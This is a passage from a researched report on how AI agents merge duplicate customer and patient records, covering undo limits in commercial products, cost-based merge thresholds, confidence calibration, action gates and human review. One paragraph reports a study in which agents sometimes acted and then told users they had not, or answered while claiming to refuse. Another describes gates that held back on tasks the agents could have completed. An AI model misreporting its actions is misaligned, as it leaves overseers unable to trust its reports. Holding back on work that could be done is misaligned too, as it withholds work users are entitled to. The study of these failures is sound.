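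HubSpot puts both women's activity on one timeline. It also assigns their browser cookies to the merged record, so if the second woman fills in a form on a device she has used before, HubSpot adds her answers to that record. A wrong merge can therefore keep causing misattributions long after the agent has finished.

Other systems may still use the old numbers. The firm's shipping software, for example, might list the second woman as customer 202. HubSpot lists the old numbers on the merged record, but programs that look up contacts by number can break, so HubSpot is testing an option that keeps the first record's number. This wouldn't help the shipping software find customer 202.

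A merge can also leave records in different systems inconsistent. If a firm connects HubSpot to Salesforce, only the first woman's contact continues to sync after a HubSpot merge. The second woman's Salesforce record remains but no longer syncs with HubSpot, so the team using Salesforce sees two customers while the team using HubSpot sees one. The leftover Salesforce record could help someone rebuild her HubSpot record, if they know it exists.

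### Forty events later

Suppose the second woman discovers the mistake after three months, when the merged record has forty new events. These figures are illustrative.

| Events since the merge | Number | Whose are they? |
|---|---|---|
| Online orders and messages from the first woman's email address | 14 | The first woman's |
| Calls and texts from the second woman's phone | 9 | The second woman's |
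| Phone and shop orders where the software filled in the email address | 7 | Unclear without other evidence |
| Staff notes, discounts and changes to the customer's details | 10 | Unclear, and some belong to neither |

Restoring a backup from the night before the merge would bring back both original records, but it would erase all forty events. If the backup covers the whole database, restoring it would also erase three months of every other customer's activity. The firm could save the forty events first and then add them back, but it would have to decide which customer each event belongs to.

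Splitting the record means deciding again which person each event belongs to. The first 23 events are easy to assign. The seven phone and shop orders have the first woman's email address only because the software copied it from the merged record, so the address isn't evidence of who placed them. A payment card or delivery address might identify the buyer.

Some of the last ten events belong to neither woman. Suppose customers who spend $1,000 in a year get a discount, and the women spent $600 and $500. The merged record qualified with $1,100, but neither woman qualified on her own, so the firm has to withdraw the discount rather than assign it to one of them.

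If each of the 17 unclear events takes ten minutes to investigate, undoing one merge takes nearly three hours. An agent that made 100 such merges in an afternoon would create more than 280 hours of work, not counting the time needed to find the merges.

### What products can undo

Google says users of Google Contacts can separate a merged contact or restore the whole address book to an earlier state. According to its page *Edit or delete contacts*, restoring is possible for up to 30 days and undoes every change at once. Contacts added after the chosen time disappear, so users have to export them first and add them back.

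HubSpot has no unmerge function. Staff can remove the second person's email address from the merged contact and create a new contact with it. But the second Maria had no email address on file, so staff would have to rebuild her record from the merged record's history. Staff can export the values from before a merge for up to 90 days, but only if they made the merge in HubSpot's data quality tool.

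Rejecting a merge is easier to reverse than making one. According to HubSpot's *Review and manage duplicate records*, staff can undo the rejection of a suggested pair within 14 days, but they can't undo a merge.

In *Automatically merged contact*, HubSpot user brannylin reported that one person's record had vanished and that her activity now appeared under someone else's name. Someone replied suggesting that both people had submitted a form from the same browser, and advised creating a second record and separating the data by hand.

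Salesforce keeps deleted records in a Recycle Bin for up to 15 days, according to Salesforce's *SObject Deletes*. Restoring the second woman's record from there doesn't return her invoice, which stays linked to the first woman's record. Plauti's *Restoring Merges* describes an add-on that also restores such links, but only if the add-on tracked the merge and the deleted record is still in the bin.

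These periods are short if people are slow to notice errors. Suppose a false merge has a 10% chance of being noticed each week. The chance that someone notices it is then about 20% within 15 days, 36% within 30 days and 74% within 90 days.

Other products can unmerge records, but they differ in how they handle what happened after the merge. Less Annoying CRM restores both originals and also keeps the merged record, so the firm ends up with three records. For loyalty programmes, Salesforce's *Unmerge Memberships Action* returns members to the tier, points and vouchers they had before the merge. The firm still has to work out who earned any points after the merge.

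Workday, which makes personnel software, has different rules for undoing a merge depending on the kind of data. Its *Reference* page on unmerge operations, last updated in June 2023, lists nine rules. Some restore both records to their original state, while others keep later changes on the surviving record.

For passports and national ID numbers, Workday requires users to rescind certain later changes before they can unmerge. In other cases, the unmerge goes ahead, but anything added since the merge stays on the surviving record. If someone had entered the second woman's new passport during that time, it would stay in the first woman's file.

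### Separating patients' records

Hospitals face the same problem with overlays. Staff typically have to separate the two patients' information by hand. They compare each visit, test result and prescription with registration forms and other documents from the day, then move it to the right patient's record.

Mistakes in separating a merged record can be dangerous. Suppose a nurse recorded a penicillin allergy while two patients shared a record. If staff then assign the allergy to the wrong patient, a doctor may give penicillin to the patient who is allergic. Until someone has checked with both patients, it is safer to show a warning in both records.

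Many hospitals keep a master patient index, which gives each patient one identifier and maps it to the numbers used by different departments. Staff can unmerge two patients in the index, but this doesn't separate the notes doctors wrote when they thought they were treating one person.

FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, lets hospitals link patient records as well as replace them. It has four types of link:

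- *replaced-by* marks a record that is no longer in use and points to the one that takes its place.
- *replaces* points back to the old record.
- *refer* marks a record that is still valid but points to another as the main source of information.
- *seealso* connects two valid records that describe the same person.

A wrong *seealso* link is easy to remove because each record still has its own data. A wrong *replaced-by* link can be harder to reverse because a test result in FHIR is a separate record that names its patient, and the hospital may have changed the results under the replaced record to name the other patient record. Removing the link then restores the replaced record without its results, and the hospital needs earlier versions of the results to see which record each one originally named. The standard's fifth release includes a draft merge operation with a preview, so staff can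 check the outcome before committing to it.

### What agents can do through connectors

Agents often use these products through connectors built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving language models access to tools. The official connectors for Google Contacts, HubSpot and Salesforce don't list a merge tool.

Google offers three tools, all read-only. HubSpot lets agents create and update records, but the tool must first show the user a summary of the proposed changes and get explicit confirmation. HubSpot says some agent programs may have tools that are not on the public list.

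The most complete connector in Salesforce's *SObject All MCP Server* can create, update and delete records. An agent could use it to copy the second woman's phone number into the first woman's record and then delete the second record. This would lose much the same information as a merge, but the database's history would not show a merge.

Salesforce recommends its deletion connector for cleaning up duplicates. One of its example requests is to find leads with the same email address and "delete the older copies". If a couple shared an email address, the agent would delete one partner's record. Salesforce advises firms to require human review before deletions wherever possible. The agent can't restore a deleted record itself, because the connector has no tool for that.

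Firms can also give agents a merge tool. Salesforce lets customers build tools from their own code, and its programming language has a merge command. HubSpot's *Merge two contacts* (2026) describes a programming interface that needs only the ID numbers of the two records and permission to edit contacts. The request has no field for a reason or evidence. By contrast, staff need a specific permission to merge records in HubSpot's own interface.

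Some outside companies already sell this ability. Workato's *Google Contacts MCP server* can merge contacts, and its example requests include "Merge these duplicate contacts for Sarah". On Salesforce AppExchange, the maker of the OneMerge add-on advertises an agent that resolves routine duplicates by itself and leaves complex or sensitive cases to people.

### Linking records instead of merging them

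If the agent links the two Maria Garcias' records instead of merging them, removing the link separates them again. IBM's *Maintaining record and entity linkage* describes a system in which staff can join groups of linked records, move a record between groups or unlink it. The exception is the oldest record in a group, which the system treats as the group's centre. To separate it, staff have to remove the other records from the group.

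A link also helps with the forty events, as long as each new event goes to one of the original records. A call from the second woman's phone would go to record 202 and stay there after the link is removed. But when a staff member adds a note while viewing both records as one customer, the software still has to assign the note to one of them, and it may pick the wrong one.

Linked records are harder to use than merged ones. Every program that reads the data has to follow the links, and any that doesn't will treat one customer as two. When linked records disagree, each program also needs a rule for which value to show. While a wrong link is in place, it can do as much harm as a wrong merge, because an agent that reads both records as one customer may ask one woman to pay another's invoice.

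### Keeping the source records unchanged

Master-data systems collect records from a firm's other systems and combine them into one profile per customer. If such a system keeps each source record as it arrived, it can recalculate the profiles after a split.

Reltio, which makes one of these systems, separates profiles into units called contributors. If the firm using the system loaded the two Marias' records in separate requests, each record is its own contributor, and staff can unmerge them. If it loaded them together as one customer, they form a single contributor, which staff can't unmerge directly. Staff first have to create a fake source entry, move one woman's record to it and delete that entry. The firm therefore has to plan for splits when it loads the data, before it knows where the mistakes are.

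The order of earlier merges matters too. Suppose the second Maria had two records, which the firm correctly merged before an agent added the merged record to the first Maria's profile. Reltio's ordinary unmerge restores only one of the second Maria's records and leaves the other in the first Maria's profile, while its "tree unmerge" restores both together.

If merging two people triggered further merges, as it does at OpenSanctions, a full reversal has to undo those too. Informatica, another maker of master-data software, has an option to unmerge attached records, such as addresses, along with the customer. This can slow the unmerge if there are many attached records, and it may skip some that staff had already unmerged by hand.

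### Logging each judgment

To reverse a merge, a firm needs to know that it happened and why. Reltio's *Understanding Automatic Merge by Crosswalks and Duplicate Relationships* describes a log of when a merge took place, the reason for it and which records went into it. When an agent does the merging, the log should also include the values it compared, the instructions it followed and the model it used, so that the firm can find other merges made on the same faulty basis. But the log creates another copy of people's personal data, which the firm has to protect and eventually delete.

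The log should include decisions that two records belong to different people. Otherwise, the next clean-up may merge the two Marias again for the same reason. Relativity's *Manually Merge and Unmerge Entities* says that its software stores such corrections. About 174,000 of the judgments that Smith and colleagues published from OpenSanctions are decisions that two records don't match.

HubSpot stops suggesting that two records be merged once staff have rejected the match. But the suggestion can return if one of those records later merges with a third, so a rejection doesn't always keep two people's records separate.

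Faulty matching rules also need correcting. Reltio automatically checks whether merged records still belong together, but it separates them only if no matching rule still supports the merge. If the rule that wrongly joined the two Marias is still active, this check will leave them together.

### Waiting before merging

A firm can also have the agent propose merges and carry them out only after a waiting period. Both records stay active until then, so new events go to the right woman and may show that there are two of them. Under the earlier assumption that an error has a 10% chance of being discovered each week, a 30-day wait would catch about 36% of false merges before they happened. The rate might be higher in practice, because separate records can reveal conflicts that a merge would hide.

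A month's waiting period delays correct merges too. If nine in ten proposed merges are correct, most of the affected customers will have divided histories for another month. Waiting also helps little when records rarely change. If neither Maria contacts the firm during that month, the agent will have no new evidence at the end of it.

### What a split can't take back

Splitting the record doesn't withdraw information that has already reached the wrong person. If the firm emailed the first woman a copy of the second woman's invoice, the first woman has seen the other woman's name, phone number and debt. The firm can ask her to delete the email, but she may still remember what it said.

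Decisions based on the merged record also remain in force until someone reviews them. The firm may have refused the first woman credit because of the second woman's debt, and the first woman may have bought from a competitor instead. A hospital can correct an overlaid record, but it cannot undo a treatment it has already given.

Other organisations may hold copies of the mistake too. If the firm passed the unpaid invoice to a debt collector under the first woman's email address, splitting the record won't stop the collector from writing to her. The firm has to tell the collector about the error, which it can do only if it kept a list of where it sent the data.

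## How sure should an agent be before it merges?

An agent should be much more than 50% sure before it merges two records, because a false merge can take hours to undo, while a false split may only lead to a duplicate letter or a slower support call. The exact threshold depends on how much more harm a false merge would do than a false split.

Let p be the probability that two records describe the same person, C_M the cost of a false merge, and C_S the cost of leaving one person's records split. If the agent merges the records, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_M. If it leaves them separate, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_S. Merging is cheaper when the first cost is lower than the second, which rearranges to:

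p > C_M / (C_M + C_S)

The rule is simpler in odds: merge only if the odds of a match are higher than C_M divided by C_S.

Suppose a false merge costs the firm $250, mostly in staff time, and a false split costs $5. The ratio is 50 to 1, so the agent should merge only if p is above 50/51, or about 0.98. The table applies the rule to three pairs from earlier examples.

| Cost of a false merge to a false split | Threshold | Two Maria Garcias in one city (80%) | José Garcia and his son (96%) | Same names and birth date, file of a million (98.9%) |
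|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| 10 to 1 | 0.91 | Keep separate | Merge | Merge |
| 50 to 1 | 0.98 | Keep separate | Keep separate | Merge |
| 100 to 1 | 0.99 | Keep separate | Keep separate | Keep separate |

Researchers often use much lower thresholds. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) linked records in California voter registers whenever the probability of a match was above 0.5, which treats a wrong merge and a missed one as equally bad. The threshold that gives the best F1 is even lower. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, note that with calibrated scores this threshold is half the best F1. If the best F1 is 0.95, the program accepts every pair above 0.475, including some that are more likely wrong than right.

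### Fifty false merges in ten thousand

Even a high threshold lets many errors through if the agent makes enough merges. Suppose it merges 10,000 pairs of records whose true probability of belonging to the same person averages 0.995. About 50 of these merges will be wrong, which puts around 100 people in a record with a stranger.

Under the rule, these merges are still worth making, because the 50 errors cost $12,500, while leaving every pair unmerged would have cost nearly $50,000. The rule keeps the total cost down but doesn't limit how many people the errors affect. A firm that will accept only five false merges in 10,000 needs an average match probability of at least 0.9995 among the pairs it merges, even if its costs would justify a lower one.

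The result also depends on what the firm includes in C_M. If it counts only its own staff time, it will set the threshold too low, because part of the harm falls on the people whose records it merged. C_M also varies between pairs, since merging two entries on a mailing list does less damage than merging two patients' medical records.

### A link needs less certainty

Suppose $200 of the $250 is the cost of separating the records and $50 is the harm done while they were joined. If the agent links the records instead of merging them, a wrong link costs only about $50, because undoing it costs almost nothing. The ratio then falls to 10 to 1 and the threshold to 0.91.

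A correct link may also save less than a correct merge, because some programs will ignore the link. If it saves $2.50 instead of $5, the ratio is 20 to 1 and the threshold is 0.95.

This lower threshold is justified only for mistakes that someone can undo. The agent could link the records at 0.91 but wait for stronger evidence before it emails anyone an invoice.

### When the agent can ask

An agent that can ask a colleague or customer has a third option. Suppose a question costs $1 and the answer always settles the matter. Merging is cheaper than asking only if (1 − p) × $250 is less than $1, which means p is above 0.996. Keeping the records separate is cheaper than asking only if p × $5 is less than $1, which means p is below 0.2. If p is between 0.2 and 0.996, the agent should ask. Fellegi and Sunter's model has the same three outcomes, but here the thresholds are based on costs.

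*Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) derives a similar rule. In the simplest case, a program should link two records only if the chance of error is below the penalty for leaving the pair undecided divided by the penalty for a false match. That ratio is 1/250 here. The rule is stricter if the record may belong with a different one and a false match would then carry a larger penalty. For example, if "J. Garcia" is Jorge but the agent merges that record with Julia's, it combines two people's records and also leaves Jorge's split.

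An agent's questions are most useful when they are about pairs close to the merge threshold. Muric and Minton point out that when both errors cost the same, checking a pair is worth most when the probability of a match is 0.5. If a wrong merge costs 50 times as much as a missed one, checking is worth most at about 0.98, where merging the records and keeping them separate each have an expected cost of $4.90. At 0.5, keeping them separate has an expected cost of $2.50.

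### Probabilities from matching programs

All these thresholds depend on p being accurate. Suppose an agent gives a score of 0.99 to pairs of which only 95% are true matches. Under the rule, the agent would merge them all, at an average cost of $12.50 per pair, when leaving them separate would cost an average of $4.75.

Statistical matchers calculate the probability that two records belong to the same person, but that probability is only as accurate as the assumptions behind it. For José Garcia and his son, the calculation that treated name and address as independent would justify merging even if a false merge were 1,000 times as bad as a split. *A Flexible Model for Record Linkage* (2024) describes a matcher that also estimates the share of its links that are wrong. Keeping that estimate below 10% required a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7, but the estimate was too low, and the links were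 about as accurate as they were with a threshold of 0.5.

A program trained on labelled pairs can do better. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to match products, research papers, songs and companies. To measure its *expected calibration error*, they grouped pairs by score, found the gap between each group's average score and its share of true matches, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. The error ranged from 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points across six datasets.

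Even excellent averages like these are weak evidence about the high scores that lead to merges. In the worst group, the gap averaged 31 to 93 percentage points, depending on the dataset, although those groups held few pairs. A serious error among the high scores can barely change the average. Suppose a program correctly scores 9,000 obvious non-matches near 0 and gives 0.99 to 1,000 other pairs, of which only 950 match. Its calibration error is only 0.4 percentage points, but 5% of its merges are wrong, instead of the 1% its scores imply.

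Kamsteeg and colleagues also tried *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw output by a constant chosen on labelled pairs before converting it to a probability. The best constant was usually above 1, which moves scores towards 0.5, so the original scores were overconfident. It cut the average calibration error by up to 24% but did not reliably reduce the largest gaps. Temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged, so it can't help a program tell a father from his son.

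### Confidence from language models

One way to score a pair of records with a language model is to ask for a one-word answer and, where possible, read the probabilities the model gave to "same" and "different". For some small models, such as the Qwen model tested on Malayalam names, these probabilities separate true pairs from false ones better than the answers do. But probabilities that rank pairs well don't guarantee that nine in ten pairs scored 0.9 are matches.

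Token probabilities are less informative when a model reasons before it answers, because much of its uncertainty is in the reasoning rather than the final word. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the confidence models stated in words separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons involving reasoning models.

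As the paper's title suggests, a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. *Position* (2026) notes that current models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters claimed near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, so the stated confidence of small models may be almost uninformative. None of these three papers is about matching records.

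Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicate Importance Estimation and Decoupled Rationale-Score Distillation for Entity Alignment*, trained a small model to give both a verdict and a similarity score in a matching task. In one version, the scores it learned from came from a larger model that had seen the right answer and gave a verdict along with each score. The small model's scores then almost always agreed with its verdicts, so they didn't help find its mistakes.

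In the other version, the larger model produced the example scores without seeing the answer or giving a verdict. The small model's score and verdict then conflicted on 13.3% of 5,000 test pairs. If people had checked all of these pairs and corrected the errors, F1 would have risen modestly, from 0.886 to 0.909. By calculation from the published figures, they would have had to check about 665 pairs to correct 139 errors, and 490 errors would have remained.

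An agent can also ask the model several times and see how often it gives the same answer. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) uses this kind of variation to find table entries that a model may have linked to the wrong entity. But agreement isn't a calibrated probability either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the most common answer from several runs and averaged the confidence the model stated when it gave that answer. The calibration error was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Special training reduced the errors to 9.7 and 18.2, which are still far too large for a threshold of 0.98.

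Repeating the question also can't make up for missing information. If the prompt assumes a match, the model may call the two Maria Garcias the same person ten times out of ten. Ten runs are too few to produce a score between 0.9 and 1, where the threshold lies.

For some pairs of records, the best response is to give no verdict. Dasanaike had an agent check 100 matches between names, half of them from the quarter of matches in which the matching program was least confident. The agent declined to judge 31, mostly obscure names or names shared by several people or places. Researchers who checked pairs of California voters by hand for *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* also marked some as impossible to determine.

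### The same score in another database

A match score calibrated on one database can be badly wrong on another, even if the records look alike. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) points out that family names vary in frequency between places and over time, so the probabilities behind the score have to change too.

In the firm's file, one person in 100 is called Garcia and one in 50 is called Maria, and two records that agree on both names and the city have an 80% probability of belonging to the same person. Suppose someone tuned the matcher on another file of the same size, where one person in 1,000 is called Garcia and one in 100 is called Maria. The same agreement would give a probability of 98.8%. If the firm used that matcher unchanged, it would merge the two Maria Garcias at a threshold of 98%. One in five merges like this would be wrong, although the scores imply about one in 80.

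The share of true matches among the candidate pairs also matters. Suppose a score of 0.99 is accurate on a test set where half of the pairs match, but only one pair in ten matches in the firm's file. The odds of a match at that score fall from 99:1 to 11:1, or a probability of about 92%. The firm can correct for this by multiplying the odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones, but only if the pairs are otherwise similar. If more people in the file share names, for example, the scores would need a separate correction.

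Kim and colleagues trained a model on data in which 76.8% of the pairs were matches, and they attribute its tendency to answer "same" to this imbalance. On test data with about as many matches as non-matches, the model found 97% of the true matches, but 19% of the pairs it labeled as matches were not.

### Choosing a cutoff by counting errors

A firm can label a sample of its own record pairs, count the errors at different cutoffs, and choose the cutoff whose errors do the least harm. This works even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities, as long as they rank the pairs well.

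*Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) reports the kind of counts this requires. The study used 2,000 payment descriptions from Mastercard that experts had already matched to merchants. For each description, two language models chose one of about 20 candidate merchants, or none, and stated their confidence. The system accepted a match only if both models chose the same merchant with enough confidence. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

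| Minimum stated confidence | Matches accepted | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,100 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 938 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 467 | 1 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.86 avoids 7 wrong matches but loses 155 correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong match is at least 22 times as bad as a missed one. Raising it further to 0.95 avoids only 4 more wrong matches and loses another 467 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong match is at least 117 times as bad. If a wrong match is 50 times as bad, 0.86 is the best of the three cutoffs, although the error counts are too small to be sure.

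The table also shows why the stated confidence shouldn't be read as a probability. Even at the lowest cutoff, 98.9% of the accepted matches were right, partly because two models had to agree. Huang and colleagues treat the stated confidence only as a ranking and warn that accuracy must be measured again on other data. A firm matching customers would have to check a sample of about 150 of its own merges, and find no errors, to be reasonably sure that at least 98% of its merges are right.

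An agent should also record pairs it is unsure about as undecided, because low confidence in a match is not evidence that two records belong to different people. The system used a separate cutoff for labelling a description "no match". Raising this cutoff from 0.80 to 0.86 added 64 of these labels, and 40 of them were wrong. If an agent recorded every uncertain pair as two different people, later clean-ups might skip those pairs and leave false splits in place.

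Agreement between the two models didn't prevent these errors. At the cutoff of 0.80, both models missed an existing match for 46 descriptions, and removing the confidence requirement would not have recovered any of those matches.

### Gates that block uncertain actions

A threshold has an effect only if something stops the agent when a score falls below it. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested such a check, which they call an action gate. It runs after the agent chooses a tool and allows the action only if the agent has identified the right target.

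One rule is to merge only if the best candidate's score is above a minimum and ahead of the second-best score by a set margin. If "J. Garcia" scores 0.91 against Julia and 0.88 against Jorge, Julia's score may be high enough, but the gap is too small. The agent should then ask which person the user means. The margin helps only if the search returns both people.

Their 60 tasks involve emails, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. They compared six methods, running each 300 times across the five models. The last column below is calculated from the other two, since no agent chose the wrong tool.

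| Method | Completed the task | Acted on the wrong target | Asked or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Show only tools relevant to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Show only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Retrieve possible targets first | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate that also records evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

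Showing the agent a list of possible targets made no difference, so finding the candidates isn't enough if the agent still has to pick one. The two gates prevented every wrong action, but they also stopped many correct ones. Agents that acted directly completed 222 of the 300 runs, while those with the confidence gate completed 95, so the gate stopped at least 127 runs in which acting directly would have succeeded.

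Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gates never asked unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only on tasks with a single plausible target. Other tasks had several plausible targets but enough information to identify the right one. When they counted correct questions on truly ambiguous tasks as successes, the confidence gate succeeded in 40.0% of runs. In the other 60%, the agent held back although it could have worked out the answer. With the gate that also recorded evidence, the agent held back in this way in about 66% of runs.

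The confidence gate replaced 78 wrong actions with 205 questions or refusals. Whether that is too cautious depends on how bad the wrong actions are. If a question and a refusal are equally bad, the gate is worth having when a wrong action is more than about 2.6 times as bad as either. Deleting the wrong customer's record probably is, but opening the wrong document may not be.

The comparison favours the gates because the agents without one had to act even on tasks where no single target was right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from being allowed to ask. The gates were also instructions in a prompt, and no program calculated or calibrated the scores, so the test shows what happens when an agent is very cautious, but not whether a threshold of 0.98 would work.

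The test is also small, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves. Agents that acted directly were wrong every time on ambiguous tasks and on calendar tasks that depended on dates or recent events, but they were never wrong on tasks where several customer accounts were plausible. The confidence gate's 95 correct actions are too few to prove that it is safe. A gate with a 3% error rate could still get 95 actions right in a row. With costs of 50 to 1, the highest acceptable error rate is 2%.

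### Do agents hold back more when mistakes cost more?

Under the cost rule, an agent should need more evidence before it changes a record than before it reads one. Liu and colleagues found little sign that agents behave this way. Across 17 models, agents correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for information. The two kinds of task also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not directly test whether agents are more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

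The models were right in 80.6% of tasks where they should have acted, but in only 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Models that were better at completing tasks were not consistently better at holding back. The study doesn't include the newest Claude and GPT models, which asked far more reliably when a search showed two matching reservations.

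In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it hadn't, or gave an answer while claiming to have refused. A firm that relied on the agent's report would miss these cases. It can avoid this by putting the threshold in the merge tool, which then rejects any merge without a high enough score from a separate matching program.

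## What can human review catch?

Statisticians call it *clerical review* when people check the pairs that a matching program leaves uncertain. In experiments with known answers, reviewers got about one difficult pair in six wrong, and on real records two reviewers often disagree. The earlier cost calculation for asking a question didn't account for this, because it assumed that the answer always settles the matter.

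### How review works

The OpenSanctions analysts compare records side by side and check where each one came from. Smith and colleagues add that the analysts may consult outside public sources when the records don't settle the matter. Without those sources, a reviewer has little more information than the matching program had. Smith and colleagues warn that the analysts still often judge on incomplete evidence, so when a model disagrees with an analyst, the analyst may be wrong.

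Reviewers have fewer sources to check for a firm's customers than for public figures. A parliament's website may list a politician's birth date, but no public page will show whether two customers named Maria Garcia are the same woman.

Some products send only the difficult cases to people. Relativity makes software that identifies whose personal data was in breached documents. Relativity's *Conflicts* says the software lists groups of records that share some details but contradict each other on others, such as two John Smiths with the same email address and different Social Security numbers. A reviewer sees the reason for the conflict and decides whether to merge the records, and the software logs the reviewer's name and the time. The two Maria Garcias would not appear on this list because nothing in their records conflicts.

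Relevance AI, which sells tools for building agents, describes an agent that removes duplicates from customer databases. Its main example uses records of companies. For each pair of records, the agent decides whether to merge them, keep them separate or ask a person, and gives its confidence and reasoning. It makes the confident merges itself and sends unclear pairs to a review queue or a Slack channel. If the records were of people, posting a pair to a channel would show both customers' details to everyone in it.

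### 20,000 pairs at a minute each

Suppose a firm has a million customer records and its matching program leaves 20,000 pairs uncertain. At one minute each, reviewing them takes about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. If two people review every pair independently, the total doubles to 667 hours, plus the time to settle their disagreements.

One minute per pair is a realistic figure for human review. In *Privacy-by-design* (2025), Kum, Ragan and colleagues had teams review uncertain pairs of real patient records at two sites. Two reviewers worked for roughly 60 to 90 minutes each, and two more spent 30 to 40 minutes each on the disagreements. For the 187 pairs at one site, that comes to between 1 and 1.4 minutes of work per pair, not counting a final meeting about the hardest ones.

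*Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers can quickly resolve a record with one clear candidate but take much longer when several candidates are plausible. In the paper's test file of 50,000 records, nearly 6,000 almost certainly had a match, but each had about five plausible candidates.

One employee with a week to clear the queue has about seven seconds per pair. The firm may instead let the agent merge more pairs without review. Suppose half of the queue scores above 0.9, and 95% of those pairs are true matches. Merging them automatically saves 167 hours of review but creates 500 false merges. At nearly three hours each, as in the earlier example, undoing them would take about 1,400 hours. Approving the same pairs in bulk has the same result, except that the log records a person's approval of merges that nobody read.

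Software makers' advice can lead firms to send fewer cases to human review. If the software lists too many groups that need no action, Relativity suggests changing which details count as identifiers so that it reports fewer conflicts. Relevance AI recommends starting with high thresholds, loosening them "as you watch outcomes", and using undone merges and disputes to adjust the agent's confidence. But most false merges go unnoticed, so a low number of undone merges may only reflect a lack of checking.

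### How often are reviewers right?

Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy only on pairs whose true status they know. Vital Record's *Behind the mask* describes an experiment in which 104 people reviewed mock records with typical problems, such as transposed digits and fathers and sons with the same name. According to *Increasing Transparent and Accountable Use of Data* (2019), participants who could see all the data were right 84.1% of the time. At that rate, reviewers would get about 3,200 of the firm's 20,000 pairs wrong. Experienced staff might do better, and the pairs in a real queue might be easier.

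Approval from such a reviewer may not be enough to justify a merge. If a reviewer is right 84% of the time for matches and non-matches alike, a verdict of "same" multiplies the odds of a match by 0.84/0.16, or about 5. The two Maria Garcia records had an 80% chance of belonging to one woman, and the verdict raises that to about 95%. This is still below the 98% threshold for merging at a firm that considers a false merge 50 times as bad as a false split.

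A second approval would raise the probability to 99% only if the second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's. Both reviewers see the same two records, and the match score already reflects the shared name and city, so even the 95% is probably too high. Either reviewer could add much more by finding a new fact, such as a birth date on an old order form.

With real records, researchers usually have to measure agreement between reviewers instead of accuracy. The table shows results from Kum and colleagues' two sites. The row for agreement by chance is calculated by assuming that both reviewers pick "same" at random, as often as the team did in its final decisions.

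| | Houston hospital records | Arthritis patient registry |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain pairs | 303 | 187 |
| Judged to be the same person in the end | 77% | 45% |
| First two reviewers agreed | 83% | 58% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 64% | 51% |
| Settled after two more reviewers | 94% | 86% |

Kum and colleagues conclude that these pairs are uncertain for algorithms but not for most people. The registry results hardly support this, because the first two reviewers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. One likely reason is that the registry had only an email address and broader details such as the zip code, while the hospital records included Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers. Kum and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages don't account for chance, and that nobody knows the right answers.

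Reviewers can also differ in how readily they call two records the same. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, a study from Laos, three people reviewed the same 5,740 flagged records and found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches. Their consensus was 3,191, which excluded at least 6% of the first reviewer's matches.

Review catches many errors when the matching program is crude. *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review* (Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that people rejected 15% to 37% of the links algorithms had made, apparently in historical US records. In *DM-FS*, a database of fatal shootings, reviewers checked 842 uncertain links between police agencies and rejected 576 (68%).

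Gupta and colleagues recommend training reviewers on pairs with known answers, measuring how often they agree and having another reviewer settle disagreements. A firm could also hide some obvious pairs in the queue to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. *Enhancing Privacy through an Interactive On-demand Incremental Information Disclosure Interface* (Kum, Ragan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that did this with 122 participants, in which 6 of every 36 pairs were easy. Only two people got more than one easy pair wrong, but the participants were volunteers in a two-hour session, and staff who have been reviewing pairs for weeks may be less attentive.

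### What should a reviewer see?

A reviewer who sees two records compared field by field can distinguish cases that get the same match score. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (Rohde, Christen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two pairs that both score 0.82. In one pair, Paula Smith and Paul Smith live in the same city and have slightly different birth dates. In the other, two records for Peter Cohen agree on everything except the city. The Smiths are different people, but the Cohen records probably belong to one person who moved.

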